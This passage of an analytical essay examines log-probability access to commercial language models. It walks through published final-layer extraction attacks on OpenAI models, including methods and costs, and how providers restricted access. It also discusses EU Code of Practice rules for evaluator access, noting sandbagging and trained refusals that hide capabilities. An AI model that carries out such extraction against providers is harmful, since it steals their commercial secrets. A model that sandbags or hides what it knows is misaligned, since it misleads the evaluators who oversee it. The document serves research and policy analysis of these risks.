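With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues attacked five models that the company was selling on 1 January 2024. OpenAI confirmed that they had recovered each model's hidden dimension exactly.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding h | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
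| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo 1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The researchers extracted the full final layer only from ada and babbage, with errors of 5 × 10⁻⁴ and 7 × 10⁻⁴. They write at one point that the layer attack worked on all five models, but in their results table they mark it as not attempted on the other three, to keep the weights secure. The last three figures in the right-hand column are therefore projections from each model's size.

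A small firm or a determined individual could afford even the highest of these estimates, $8,000. Finlayson and colleagues estimated similar costs for mapping the whole output space of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo, assuming a hidden dimension of 4,096. Their estimates were $512 with the stable method, $2,724 if the API alternated between four copies, and $16,384 without log-probabilities.

Once somebody has worked out that map, anyone with a copy can recover later outputs with fewer queries. In the toy model, two logits determine the other two. In a model with h = 4,096, a few thousand logits determine all 100,000, and Finlayson and colleagues estimate that a new complete list would take about 800 queries instead of 20,000 or more.

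### The size of GPT-3.5 Turbo

OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the hidden dimensions of the GPT-3.5 models, and they agreed. Finlayson and colleagues published an estimate for a slightly later version, which they queried in February 2024. They collected nearly 6,000 complete outputs and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th.

They nevertheless concluded that the true figure was probably 4,096, because developers have traditionally set hidden dimensions to powers of two and 4,096 is the nearest one below the measurement. Faulty outputs could explain the difference, since an output with random errors points in a new direction and adds a dimension to the count. About 504 such outputs would make a model with 4,096 dimensions look like one with 4,600.

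This is a reasonable guess, but the measurement only supports an upper limit of about 4,650. Finlayson and colleagues didn't identify 504 faulty outputs. The power-of-two convention has many exceptions, including OpenAI's babbage-002 at 1,536, GPT-2 XL at 1,600 and two of the LLaMA models at 5,120 and 6,656. OpenAI has withheld the true number, so outsiders can't check either figure.

The difference matters for inferring the model's total size. Finlayson and colleagues reason that GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used around 7 billion parameters for each token, because most known transformers with a hidden dimension of 4,096 have about that many. They add that the total could be much larger if the model was a mixture of experts, which activates only some of its parameters at a time. So a competitor could not have determined the model's total size even from an exact value of h.

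### Getting more out of the last layer

Researchers have since tried to reduce what the attack leaves unknown. The rescaling step before the final matrix gives every hidden state about the same length, so they lie on a sphere. Multiplying by W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid. An attacker who can fit that ellipsoid learns how W stretches space in each direction. This narrows the unknown matrix G to a rotation, which has about half as many free parameters. Carlini and colleagues showed that this works on Pythia-14M, a very small model.

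Recovering the ellipsoid is much harder for large models. It takes roughly h²/2 complete outputs, where h is the model's hidden dimension, whereas the basic attack takes about h. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, calculated that at OpenAI's September 2025 prices the queries would cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and more than $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, assuming the latter has a hidden dimension of 4,650. For a model on the scale of Llama 3 70B, the queries would cost over $16 million at GPT-4 Turbo's price per query.

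The attacker would then have to fit the ellipsoid, and the computing time grows with the sixth power of h. Finlayson and colleagues timed the fitting on 64 processors for dimensions from 8 to 256 and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical model with 70 billion parameters. They warn that such a long extrapolation is only a rough guide, and a better algorithm could lower the estimate. For now, this refinement takes far more computation than the original attack and still yields only the last layer.

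Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, tried to recover the shared number that log-probabilities hide. No query could reveal it if arithmetic were exact, but computers store numbers with limited precision, and the gaps between storable numbers widen as the numbers get larger. In the standard 32-bit format, the gap doubles at 32.

Chen and Gong give an example with two tokens whose logits are 30 and 28 in one case and 29.875 and 27.875 in the other. The difference is 2 both times, so the log-probabilities are identical and can't be used to tell the cases apart. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and very slightly more than 4 to the second's. In the lower case, both totals stay just under 32, where the gaps between representable numbers are small enough to preserve the excess, and the second token wins. In the higher case, the totals reach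 32, above which the gaps are wider, and the excess is lost to rounding. The totals then tie, and the first token wins if the software favours it in ties. The attacker can therefore tell the two cases apart from one reply.

By repeating such comparisons, Chen and Gong recovered the entire final layer of TinyStories-260K, a tiny model with a vocabulary of 512 tokens and a hidden dimension of 64, up to an unknown 64-by-64 matrix. They used only the chosen tokens, with no log-probabilities, and recovered the layer with a relative error of at most 4 in a million. This took about 14,300 token choices for each of at least 96 prompts.

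The result is elegant but adds little to the practical threat. The missing row it supplies has no effect on any probability, so a copy of the model would behave the same without it. The method also needs logits that stay identical from query to query. In a separate test on two small Pythia models, changing how many requests the computer processed at once altered the recovered values for 15 of 16 prompts. The researchers could hold such conditions fixed because they controlled their own servers, but a customer of a busy commercial service usually can't.

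### Why the attack stops at one layer

The final matrix is a small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B it has 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total.

The method fails on layers earlier than the final one, W. Counting dimensions works because W is linear, so adding two hidden states adds their logits. The earlier layers contain nonlinear functions, and Carlini and colleagues say that even one of these functions would break the attack. They answer "probably not" to the question of whether a direct extension could steal a whole model.

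Researchers have extracted simpler neural networks in full by making tiny changes to the input and observing how the output changes. Carlini and colleagues give several reasons why these techniques don't carry over to language models. A language model takes tokens as input, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount, and it contains components that the techniques can't handle. Production models are also orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted this way.

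Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that a better technique wouldn't recover the lower layers, because the outputs don't contain enough information about them. The evidence is a toy network with a hidden dimension of 64, whose inputs vary in only 8 directions. Khilar shows that for one lower matrix with 2,048 weights, an attacker can't determine 1,792 of the 2,048 dimensions (87.5%), because changes along them leave every output unchanged.

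That result is sound for the toy network, but it is less reassuring for a provider than it seems. The share of hidden weights is so high because the inputs use only 8 of 64 directions, and a large model trained on varied text may use far more of its space. More importantly, an attacker doesn't need weights that never affect an output, because a network with different weights and the same behaviour would be just as useful. Khilar does not prove the result for realistic models or settle whether an attacker could recover the part that does affect outputs.

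The toy network also leaked a little about its lower layer. An SVD showed that its hidden states spanned 40 dimensions, but near any one point they varied in only 7 or 8, much as a curved line has one dimension but needs a plane to contain it. An attacker could infer from this that a nonlinear layer lay below and roughly how much information passed through it, but could not learn its weights.

### What a stolen layer is worth

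Carlini and colleagues see "no immediate practical consequences" of learning the final layer. They suggest some possible uses, though none would give an attacker a copy of the model. The hidden dimension tends to track a model's total size, the stolen weights might help with other attacks, and changes in the layer over time could show how a provider's fine-tuning service works.

They argue for caution mainly because future attacks might recover more of the model. They note that most people in the field, themselves included, had dismissed model extraction as impractical until this attack recovered exact information from deployed systems for a few dollars. Confidence that attacks will always stop at one layer could be equally misplaced. This is a fair reason for a provider to be careful, but the later work by Finlayson, by Chen and Gong, and by Khilar doesn't strengthen it much, because none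 of them recovered the weights of a second layer.

Finlayson and colleagues studied the same leak and advised providers not to change their APIs. In their view, knowing h wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model, while the leak lets customers check what they are buying. An output from one training checkpoint of Pythia-70M fitted the output space of that checkpoint but not those of the checkpoints just before and after. A customer could therefore notice if a provider had swapped or retrained a model without announcing it. If the logits changed but the space stayed the same, a new hidden prompt or a partial update would be the more likely explanation.

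The ellipsoid could serve a similar purpose because it is hard to reconstruct. Finlayson and colleagues propose that a provider give its ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user claimed that the model had produced a harmful reply and the provider denied it, the third party could test whether the reply's log-probabilities lay on the ellipsoid. This would only work if the user had received log-probabilities with the reply, so a provider that withdrew them to protect its final layer would also remove the evidence.

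## What providers have withdrawn, and the reasons they gave

OpenAI began to restrict log-probabilities before anyone warned it about the extraction attack. Until October 2023, developers could have GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct return their prompt with a log-probability for every token. OpenAI then removed this option and kept it only on its base models, which are not trained to follow or refuse instructions. Auditors could therefore still score a candidate answer, but only on models that were unlikely to suppress it.

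OpenAI has given no reason on record for this change. Its API *Changelog* has two entries for October 2023, and neither concerns log-probabilities. The extraction attack is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers didn't notify providers until December and the attack doesn't use the log-probabilities of prompts. Scoring supplied text helps outsiders investigate which documents a developer trained on, and this may have worried OpenAI, but that is a guess.

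OpenAI was meanwhile preparing to offer log-probabilities on more models. Its GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chat models had launched without them, so one developer asked in *Is logprobs being deprecated* whether the company was abandoning the feature. On 15 December 2023, OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat interface, but only for output tokens.

### The change that followed the attack

Carlini and colleagues had a working attack by November 2023. In December they privately notified every service they knew to be vulnerable, along with several popular ones that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked there. They then kept the attack secret for 90 days, a standard period that gives companies time to fix a problem before it becomes public. Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The Carlini paper and one by Finlayson and colleagues on the same leak both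 came out that month.

OpenAI therefore received the warning in the same month that it brought log-probabilities to its chat models. It isn't clear which came first.

Both companies responded by limiting requests that combine logit bias with log-probabilities. According to Carlini and colleagues, the limits make the attack much more expensive but not impossible. They had little effect on auditors, who don't need to set a bias to see which answers rank below a refusal.

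Carlini and colleagues write that OpenAI and Google modified their APIs "in response to our attack". The group includes employees of both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so this explanation is more than an outsider's inference from the dates. OpenAI's changelog has no entry for 3 March 2024, so a developer who relied on it would not have learned of the restriction or the reason for it.

### OpenAI's reasoning models

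OpenAI has since restricted log-probabilities much further, following the spread of reasoning models, which write intermediate reasoning before the visible answer. Users in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quote an API error message that gives no reason for the restriction: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models."

GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, made an exception possible by introducing a reasoning effort of "none", which lets the model answer immediately. Users in the forum thread got log-probabilities from several of the versions that followed the original GPT-5. According to an article that O'Reilly republished from the newsletter Asimov's Addendum, OpenAI no longer provides log-probabilities for any GPT-5 model. That is too broad for the later versions, though it fits the error message for the original GPT-5.

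One user found that GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token, while GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 returned a server error to anyone who asked for two or more. Another user later got all 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini. These failures look more like faults than a policy, because the API has a separate message for users who aren't allowed to request log-probabilities, and these users didn't receive it.

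GPT-5.6, released in July 2026, also let users turn reasoning off, but OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* doesn't mention log-probabilities. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, tells users to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in that family, doesn't offer "none", and neither does GPT-6.1 Sol. For the newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells users to omit log-probabilities in all cases.

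| Model | Released in 2026 | Can users turn reasoning off? | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | No | None |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | No | None |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | Yes | Only with reasoning off |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | No | None |

An evaluator who built a refusal test using GPT-6 Sol's log-probabilities when the model came out could not have repeated it on GPT-6.1 Sol, released a week later. GPT-6.1 Terra still allows the test, but it reasons by default, so the evaluator would be studying the model in a mode that many customers don't use.

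Repeated sampling is also less practical on the GPT-6.2 models. OpenAI tells users to omit the temperature setting as well, so an auditor can't raise it to make a suppressed answer appear more often. The lowest reasoning effort it recommends is "low", so each sample may include reasoning that the auditor has to pay for.

OpenAI does not explain any of this in its guides to the two generations. The closest it comes is a general remark in its API reference that support for settings can vary between models, "particularly for newer reasoning models".

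### Google's Gemini models

Google sells access to its Gemini models through two services, the Gemini API and its cloud platform, Vertex AI. When Dong announced log-probabilities on Vertex AI in July 2025, he wrote that the model's reasoning was "no longer a black box". He suggested that a company could send a classification to a human reviewer when the two most likely labels had similar probabilities, or accept only labels with a probability above 90%. It could also average an answer's log-probabilities to judge how well the documents given to the model supported the answer.

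About three months later, users of the Gemini API began to lose access to log-probabilities. In the forum thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a developer reported that a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash had worked one day and failed the next, with no change to the code. Others had the same problem from about 24 October 2025, and none had found an announcement. Gemini 2.0 Flash still returned log-probabilities, and one user got them from Gemini 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI.

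Access to log-probabilities could depend as much on the interface as on the model. In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a user who sent Gemini 2.0 Flash a request in OpenAI's format got an error because Google's software didn't recognise the log-probability field.

Users later lost log-probabilities on Vertex AI too. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, one user reported that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had both stopped returning them that day. Another confirmed it, guessed that the models were about to leave preview, and then added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped too. The failure on 2.5 may have been temporary, because J_Kvt later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that 2.5 Flash worked perfectly.

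J_Kvt couldn't get log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash on either service, and asked Google whether this was a bug or deliberate. A reply in August 2026 described it as "WAI" ("working as intended") and added that the 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities. The reply gave no reason and didn't address J_Kvt's question about future models.

The reply is the best available evidence that Google made the change on purpose, but it doesn't show whether its author works for Google. The other threads show only which requests failed. A user can't tell from an error message whether a company has changed its policy, introduced a bug or moved a feature to a more expensive service.

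### Anthropic, xAI and open-weight models

According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic has never provided log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues name it as a provider that was safe from their attack because it didn't offer logit bias. However, starting with the Claude 4.6 models, Anthropic removed a related feature that let developers write the opening words of a reply for the model to continue. An auditor without log-probabilities could have used this feature to start a reply with "The answer is" and see which letter came next.

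xAI's API appears to offer log-probabilities, at least for some models. A software library from Pydantic includes settings for requesting them from xAI, with up to 20 alternatives per token. But a setting in a third party's library doesn't show which of xAI's Grok models will honour it. In xAI's *Chat Completions*, a reference page for developers, the company marks another setting, the frequency penalty, as unsupported by reasoning models, so an auditor shouldn't assume that log-probabilities work on all of them. The auditing tool LLM-FACETS obtains token probabilities from both xAI and DeepSeek.

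DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot have all released models with downloadable weights, and their API policies matter much less for those models. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model and read all its log-probabilities. The final layer is already public, so the extraction attack would reveal nothing new. The main obstacle is cost, since the largest open models need far more computing power than most outside researchers own.

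### Possible reasons for the later withdrawals

The extraction attack explains the 2024 change but explains later restrictions poorly. OpenAI and Google had already dealt with the attack by limiting logit bias, and no later attack has recovered a second layer of weights. OpenAI still allows log-probabilities on GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna when reasoning is off. If it thought log-probabilities alone endangered a model's weights, it would probably have removed them from these models too, unless it wanted to protect only its most capable ones.

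The O'Reilly article treats distillation, the training of one model to imitate another's outputs, as the most likely motive. It argues that without log-probabilities the imitating model learns less from each reply, so copying takes longer. This fits with OpenAI's removal of them from its strongest models but not from some cheaper ones. It would also fit with the large providers' practice of showing customers only summaries of their models' reasoning, reportedly in part to hinder distillation. But this is the article's reading of the companies' interests, and neither OpenAI nor Google gives distillation as the reason in its guides or announcements.

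The design of reasoning models explains OpenAI's pattern more directly, because the exception depends on whether reasoning is on. The log-probability of a final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so a provider might reasonably decide that customers would misread the number. But reasoning models can still return log-probabilities. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons before it answers, did so on Vertex AI in October 2025.

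OpenAI may also have wanted a simpler product. When it released GPT-6 Astra, it listed log-probabilities among several unsupported features, along with custom values for temperature and top_p, two settings that control how the software picks tokens. Neither setting reveals numbers from inside the model, so secrecy is a poor explanation for removing them. Fewer settings require less maintenance and testing, and the server errors on the GPT-5 models suggest that log-probabilities were causing some trouble.

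A company could have acted on all of these motives. OpenAI's own documentation supports only the link to reasoning. Google's reasons are much harder to infer, because it promoted log-probabilities on a reasoning model and then dropped them from that model's successors.

### Developers' objections

Most public complaints have come from people building products, who use log-probabilities to tell when a model is unsure. The O'Reilly article makes their case at length. A developer who sees only the chosen token can't tell when another was almost equally likely. The problem is more serious in fields such as medicine and law, where a program should pass doubtful cases to a person. Google had recommended a similar use when it launched the feature.

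The article calls on providers to restore at least the top 20 log-probabilities and to extend them to the model's reasoning. It argues that this would cost providers almost nothing, and that those who want a simple interface for ordinary customers could add a more advanced one. This answers the simplicity argument well, since OpenAI and Google both already run more than one interface. But someone trying to copy the model could sign up for the advanced interface too, so the proposal does less to address the worry about distillation, which the article accepts has some merit.

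Developers on the forums complain at least as much about unpredictability. In the October 2025 thread, a user who had relied on Gemini's log-probabilities for almost a year said the feature came and went, moved between Google's two services and changed format with software updates. A feature that can suddenly disappear is a poor basis for a product or for a safety test that an evaluator hopes to repeat on each new model.

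In *Logprobs are missing from the Chat endpoints*, a forum thread from 2023, a developer whose product depended on the log-probabilities of prompts wrote that losing them would speed up a move to open-source models. Switching is an option for a company that needs a classifier and doesn't much mind whose model it uses, but not for an auditor looking for suppressed knowledge in GPT-6.2 Astra, because an open model's log-probabilities are evidence only about that model.

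## The case for access limited to vetted evaluators

A provider can withhold log-probabilities from ordinary customers and still give them to a few approved evaluators. An evaluator could then look for suppressed answers in a model like GPT-6.2 Astra, while someone who wanted to copy the model couldn't get log-probabilities just by opening an account. The provider would know who was requesting the data and could hold them to a contract. European rules already partly provide for this arrangement, though they give the provider a lot of discretion over who gets access and what they see.

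### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way to meet the obligations on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that covers evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight developers against the Code's rules on outside testing, and four of them (Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) aren't on the Commission's list.

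Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, a signatory must get "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" to test a model before release. It can skip this if the model is no riskier than one already judged safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. The evaluators must know the subject, have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

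Under Appendix 3.4, evaluation teams should have "adequate access to the model", which can include, "as appropriate", the model's activations, gradients, and "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)". The appendix doesn't name log-probabilities, but this probably matters little, because they are calculated directly from the logits and it would be odd to argue that they aren't a form of raw output.

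The words "as appropriate" matter more, because a provider could accept that logits are on the list and still maintain that text was enough for a particular test. Samwald and colleagues define "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. Under the same appendix, signatories are to weigh the security risks of deeper access.

Other parts of the Code give an evaluator good grounds for asking for this access. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to minimise the risk that a test understates what a model can do, including through sandbagging. Appendix 3.4 also calls for enough engineering support to find "model refusals which might lead to artificially lowered capability estimates", as refusals did in the baking example.

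People who study a model after its release are in a worse position. Measure 3.5 of the Code provides for an "adequate number" of outside evaluators to have free access to the most capable version on the market, to its written reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safety measures. It doesn't mention logits, so an academic who relied on log-probabilities from a public API until the provider withdrew them can't cite it as grounds for replacement access.

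### A taxonomy of evaluator access

Charnock and colleagues published their taxonomy in January 2026 because the Code asks for appropriate access without explaining what that means in practice. They separate three dimensions that a company can vary: access to the model itself, information about it, and the time allowed for the evaluation. Information covers the training data, how the company deploys the model, its internal test results and its safety measures.

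Model access ranges from none before release, through black-box access (the evaluator sends prompts and reads replies) and grey-box access (a limited view of the model's internals), to white-box access (a full view of the internals and the ability to change them). Log-probabilities count as grey-box. The taxonomy combines the three dimensions into access levels and matches these to three standards in the Code's definition of "appropriate".

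| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Replies, written reasoning, versions without safety training, the option to turn off filters | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | AL1 plus log-probabilities, fine-tuning, control over sampling, responses of the safety filters | Substantial | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
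| AL3 | AL2 plus full access to activations, gradients, logits and filters | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

A company can offer evaluators different levels of access on different dimensions, but more access on one can't fully make up for less on another. For instance, Charnock and colleagues think an evaluator who can only send prompts and read replies would struggle to find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger), even with the entire training dataset.

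The taxonomy describes log-probability access only as viewing the log-probabilities of output tokens. It doesn't specify how many alternatives the evaluator should see at each position, or whether the evaluator can submit an answer for scoring. A provider could meet the description by returning either five alternatives or the whole vocabulary, although the whole vocabulary would be far more useful to an auditor. Charnock and colleagues also classify viewing logits as grey-box access, but leave it out of AL2 and include full access to logits in AL3. The Code mentions logits, which the taxonomy reserves for its top level, but omits log-probabilities, which the taxonomy recommends for the middle level.

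How often the Code requires AL2 is debatable. Charnock and colleagues treat AL1 as the minimum, suggesting it for minor updates or low-risk models and AL2 for releases with a significant jump in capability. But a recital to the Code states that appropriate measures will "often require" at least the state of the art. If log-probabilities are part of the state of the art, evaluators of leading models should often receive them.

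The argument's weak point is its evidence that companies have provided log-probabilities. Charnock and colleagues cite OpenAI in 2023, but OpenAI has since stopped offering them on its newest models. A provider could argue that industry practice has changed. However, the Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, so one company's change shouldn't lower the standard. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they worked from public information and that people can reasonably disagree about what the Code requires.

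### What log-probabilities add for a vetted evaluator

Charnock and colleagues recommend log-probabilities mainly because they reduce the variance of test results. In Miller's example, reading the probability of the right answer on 100 questions is as precise as sampling one answer to each of 300 questions. A company that can't give evaluators more time could therefore partly compensate by giving them log-probabilities.

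Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples an evaluator needs, but not the work of designing new tests or repeating failed ones. Charnock and colleagues observe that evaluators usually can't do either in three weeks or less, and that they usually need more time to make use of deeper access. The saving in samples also disappears when the model reasons before answering.

The argument from hidden answers also changes for vetted evaluators, because they have other ways to get past a trained refusal that the public usually lacks. AL1 already includes a "helpful-only" model, a version without the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. In the baking example, this version would probably just write "B", and the auditor could grade the text. A model's written reasoning could also show whether it was holding something back.

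Log-probabilities still have two advantages over a helpful-only version of the model. Such a version may not exist, and the Code calls for one only if it does. It is also a different model from the one customers use, so an evaluator who wants to know what knowledge the released model withholds when it refuses has to test the released model.

Log-probabilities are also less dangerous to share than helpful-only models. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who uses a helpful-only model to assist with a cyberattack. Log-probabilities from the released model could reveal part of its last layer, which would hurt the company commercially but would not help anyone carry out an attack. The taxonomy nonetheless places helpful-only models at the lowest access level (AL1) and log-probabilities one level up (AL2), next to unfiltered fine-tuning, because it sorts methods by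 how far they reach into the model and by current practice, neither of which measures harm. On grounds of risk alone, a company could add log-probabilities to an AL1 evaluation before anything else from AL2.

### Keeping the access secure

Evaluators who work for several companies could leak one company's secrets to another, even by accident, and an evaluator with access to log-probabilities could attempt the extraction attack. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage both risks with safeguards that other industries already use.

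Some safeguards for evaluator access are technical. An evaluator can run tests through a special API while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can issue temporary accounts that expire automatically, limit each person's access to what their role requires, and log who connected and what they did. The company and the evaluator can also sign a contract with non-disclosure terms and rules for the test. For the most sensitive material, evaluators can work on site, with screened staff, escorts, dedicated reading rooms for documents, and a ban on connecting outside devices to the wireless network.

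Researchers have also proposed secure enclaves, protected areas of a computer in which evaluators can run tests without either side exposing its secrets to the other. Enclaves are currently hard to use because all parties have to be online at the same time, and these privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for computations on the scale of a large model.

The simpler safeguards have drawbacks too. Remote access gives attackers another route to the model. Company staff have to set up accounts, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions, and those who know how to do this may not have time. A longer evaluation can delay a release, or the company may keep changing the model during the evaluation, so that the evaluators test a different version from the one it sells. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms to shorten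 negotiations. They don't quantify any of these drawbacks, so it is hard to check their view that the benefits might outweigh them.

The risk of an extraction attack depends heavily on whether the evaluator gets short lists of log-probabilities or complete logits. An evaluator who gets lists of 20 log-probabilities and can't set logit bias can't run the attack that Carlini and colleagues demonstrated. With complete logits, the attack needs only slightly more prompts than the model's hidden dimension. Running WMDP's 3,668 questions once on a model with a hidden dimension of 2,048 could therefore yield enough data to recover the final layer, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. The largest models probably need more prompts than WMDP contains, but a few benchmarks together would supply them.

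Logging wouldn't reveal model extraction, because the evaluator would send only ordinary test questions and do the extraction afterwards on their own computer. A company that gives evaluators access to complete logits has to either rely on a contract or keep the logits on its own machines and let evaluators take away only the results.

Appendix 3.5 of the Code also bars signatories from storing or analysing an outside evaluator's inputs and outputs without "express permission". This protects the test, since a company that kept the questions could train its next model on them. But while the company can record the times and number of queries, it can't read them to look for an attack unless the evaluator agrees. The two sides would need to settle in the contract, before testing starts, whether the company may do so.

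### Microsoft's objections to prescribed access

Microsoft objected to the access provisions in the second and third drafts of the Code. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, it criticised a requirement to give outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access, which it said went far beyond the current norm of companies giving selected assessors access under strict guidelines. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the drafters to replace the emphasis on grey-box and white-box access with more flexible ways of working with outside experts.

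Microsoft Deutschland GmbH sent both papers to the German economics ministry, on 10 February and 8 April 2025. The Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), an entry in Germany's public register of lobbying, names the company as the submitter.

Microsoft's main argument was that the AI Act lets providers choose between internal and external testing, so the Code shouldn't make external testing compulsory. It added that the science of evaluation is young, that few outsiders can assess these risks well, and that nobody has established how to tell a valid external test from a poor one. It therefore argued that forcing companies to pay for such tests would use up limited safety resources for an uncertain return. Microsoft preferred to encourage external testing only when a model posed new risks, the provider lacked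 the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. It also suggested alternatives, such as outside contributions to internal tests and rewards for people who report faults.

*Position Statement*, from the think tank interface, responds to the point about scarce assessors by arguing that a firm requirement would create the demand new evaluation organisations need to enter the market, and that costs would then fall. Until then, a company could claim an exemption if a four-week search found nobody qualified. The final Code is close to this position. It makes external testing the default for signatories and gives a public call open for 20 business days (four weeks) as its example of a reasonable search.

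Microsoft's alternatives are also poor substitutes when evaluators are looking for suppressed knowledge. Someone looking for faults through a public API that returns only text sees no more than any other customer, and can't see what a model ranks just below its refusal. Microsoft's objection to fixed lists of methods is stronger, since an evaluator who tests a helpful-only model may not need gradients. The words "as appropriate" in the final appendix allow for this, and Microsoft has now signed the Code.

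### Who chooses the evaluators

People outside the companies have a different reason to distrust vetting: it can let the company under test choose its own examiner. The Code doesn't remove this problem, because the signatory appoints the evaluators for tests before release and writes the criteria for choosing which evaluators get access afterwards. A company could pick the qualified candidate least likely to ask for logits, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason not to press for them.

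Samwald and colleagues include several protections against this. An independent evaluator must have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and must reach its conclusions free from the company's control. The company has to publish its criteria for granting post-release access. For the earlier tests, it has to tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, why it chose the evaluator and what access it gave. For research after release, it can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings by more than 30 business days.

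These rules would make it hard for a company to defend appointing an obviously friendly evaluator. They are less effective against a company that picks a competent evaluator and gives it only the model's text output, because the AI Office would have to notice that text wasn't enough. The public might never find out, since companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

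A regulator could avoid the problem by testing models itself or choosing who does. The Commission's powers to demand access to models were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Using these powers well takes skilled staff. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and to change its hiring rules to attract technical experts. Open access needs no such body, because anybody with an account can run the test without approval.

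## Does a highly ranked answer show that the model knows it?

Once auditors have log-probabilities, from a public API or under a contract, they still have to interpret them. In the baking example, the correct gas ranked just below a refusal, and it was natural to conclude that the model knew the answer and wouldn't give it. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The correct answer ranks highly.
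2. It ranks higher than guessing or word association would put it.
3. The ranking depends on what the question asks.
4. The model is withholding the answer, as opposed to being unsure of it.

An auditor can check the first premise by reading a single list of log-probabilities, but checking the others requires a comparison with another question, another answer or another model.

### How often the correct answer ranks highly

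The most direct evidence comes from Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*. They put factual questions to nine open models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The questions covered general knowledge (from DBPedia), films (from IMDB) and books (from GoodReads). Their measure, Hits@k, is the share of questions for which the correct answer appears among the model's k likeliest tokens:

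Hits@k = (questions with the correct answer in the top k) / (all questions)

The prompt asked for a very short answer, or "unsure" if the model didn't know. It gave one example of each, using the capital of China and the capital of an invented country called Wernythedia. In one case, a model named Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving a high probability to Olympia, the correct answer.

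The table shows results for four of the models on the most popular tenth of DBPedia's subjects.

| Model | Correct in the written answer | Hits@5 | Hits@10 | Hits@50 | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.8% | 48.3% | 61.3% | 83.4% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11.2% | 57.8% | 67.9% | 86.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2 72B | 17.3% | 54.5% | 62.4% | 83.6% | 90.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 16.5% | 32.8% | 42.1% | 63.2% | 73.8% |

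These figures come from the paper's detailed results. In the main text, Tao and colleagues give Llama 3 8B a Hits@5 of 57.9% on DBPedia, which is higher than each of their detailed figures for popular, middling and obscure subjects. Customers of an API that lists only 20 tokens couldn't compute the last two columns.

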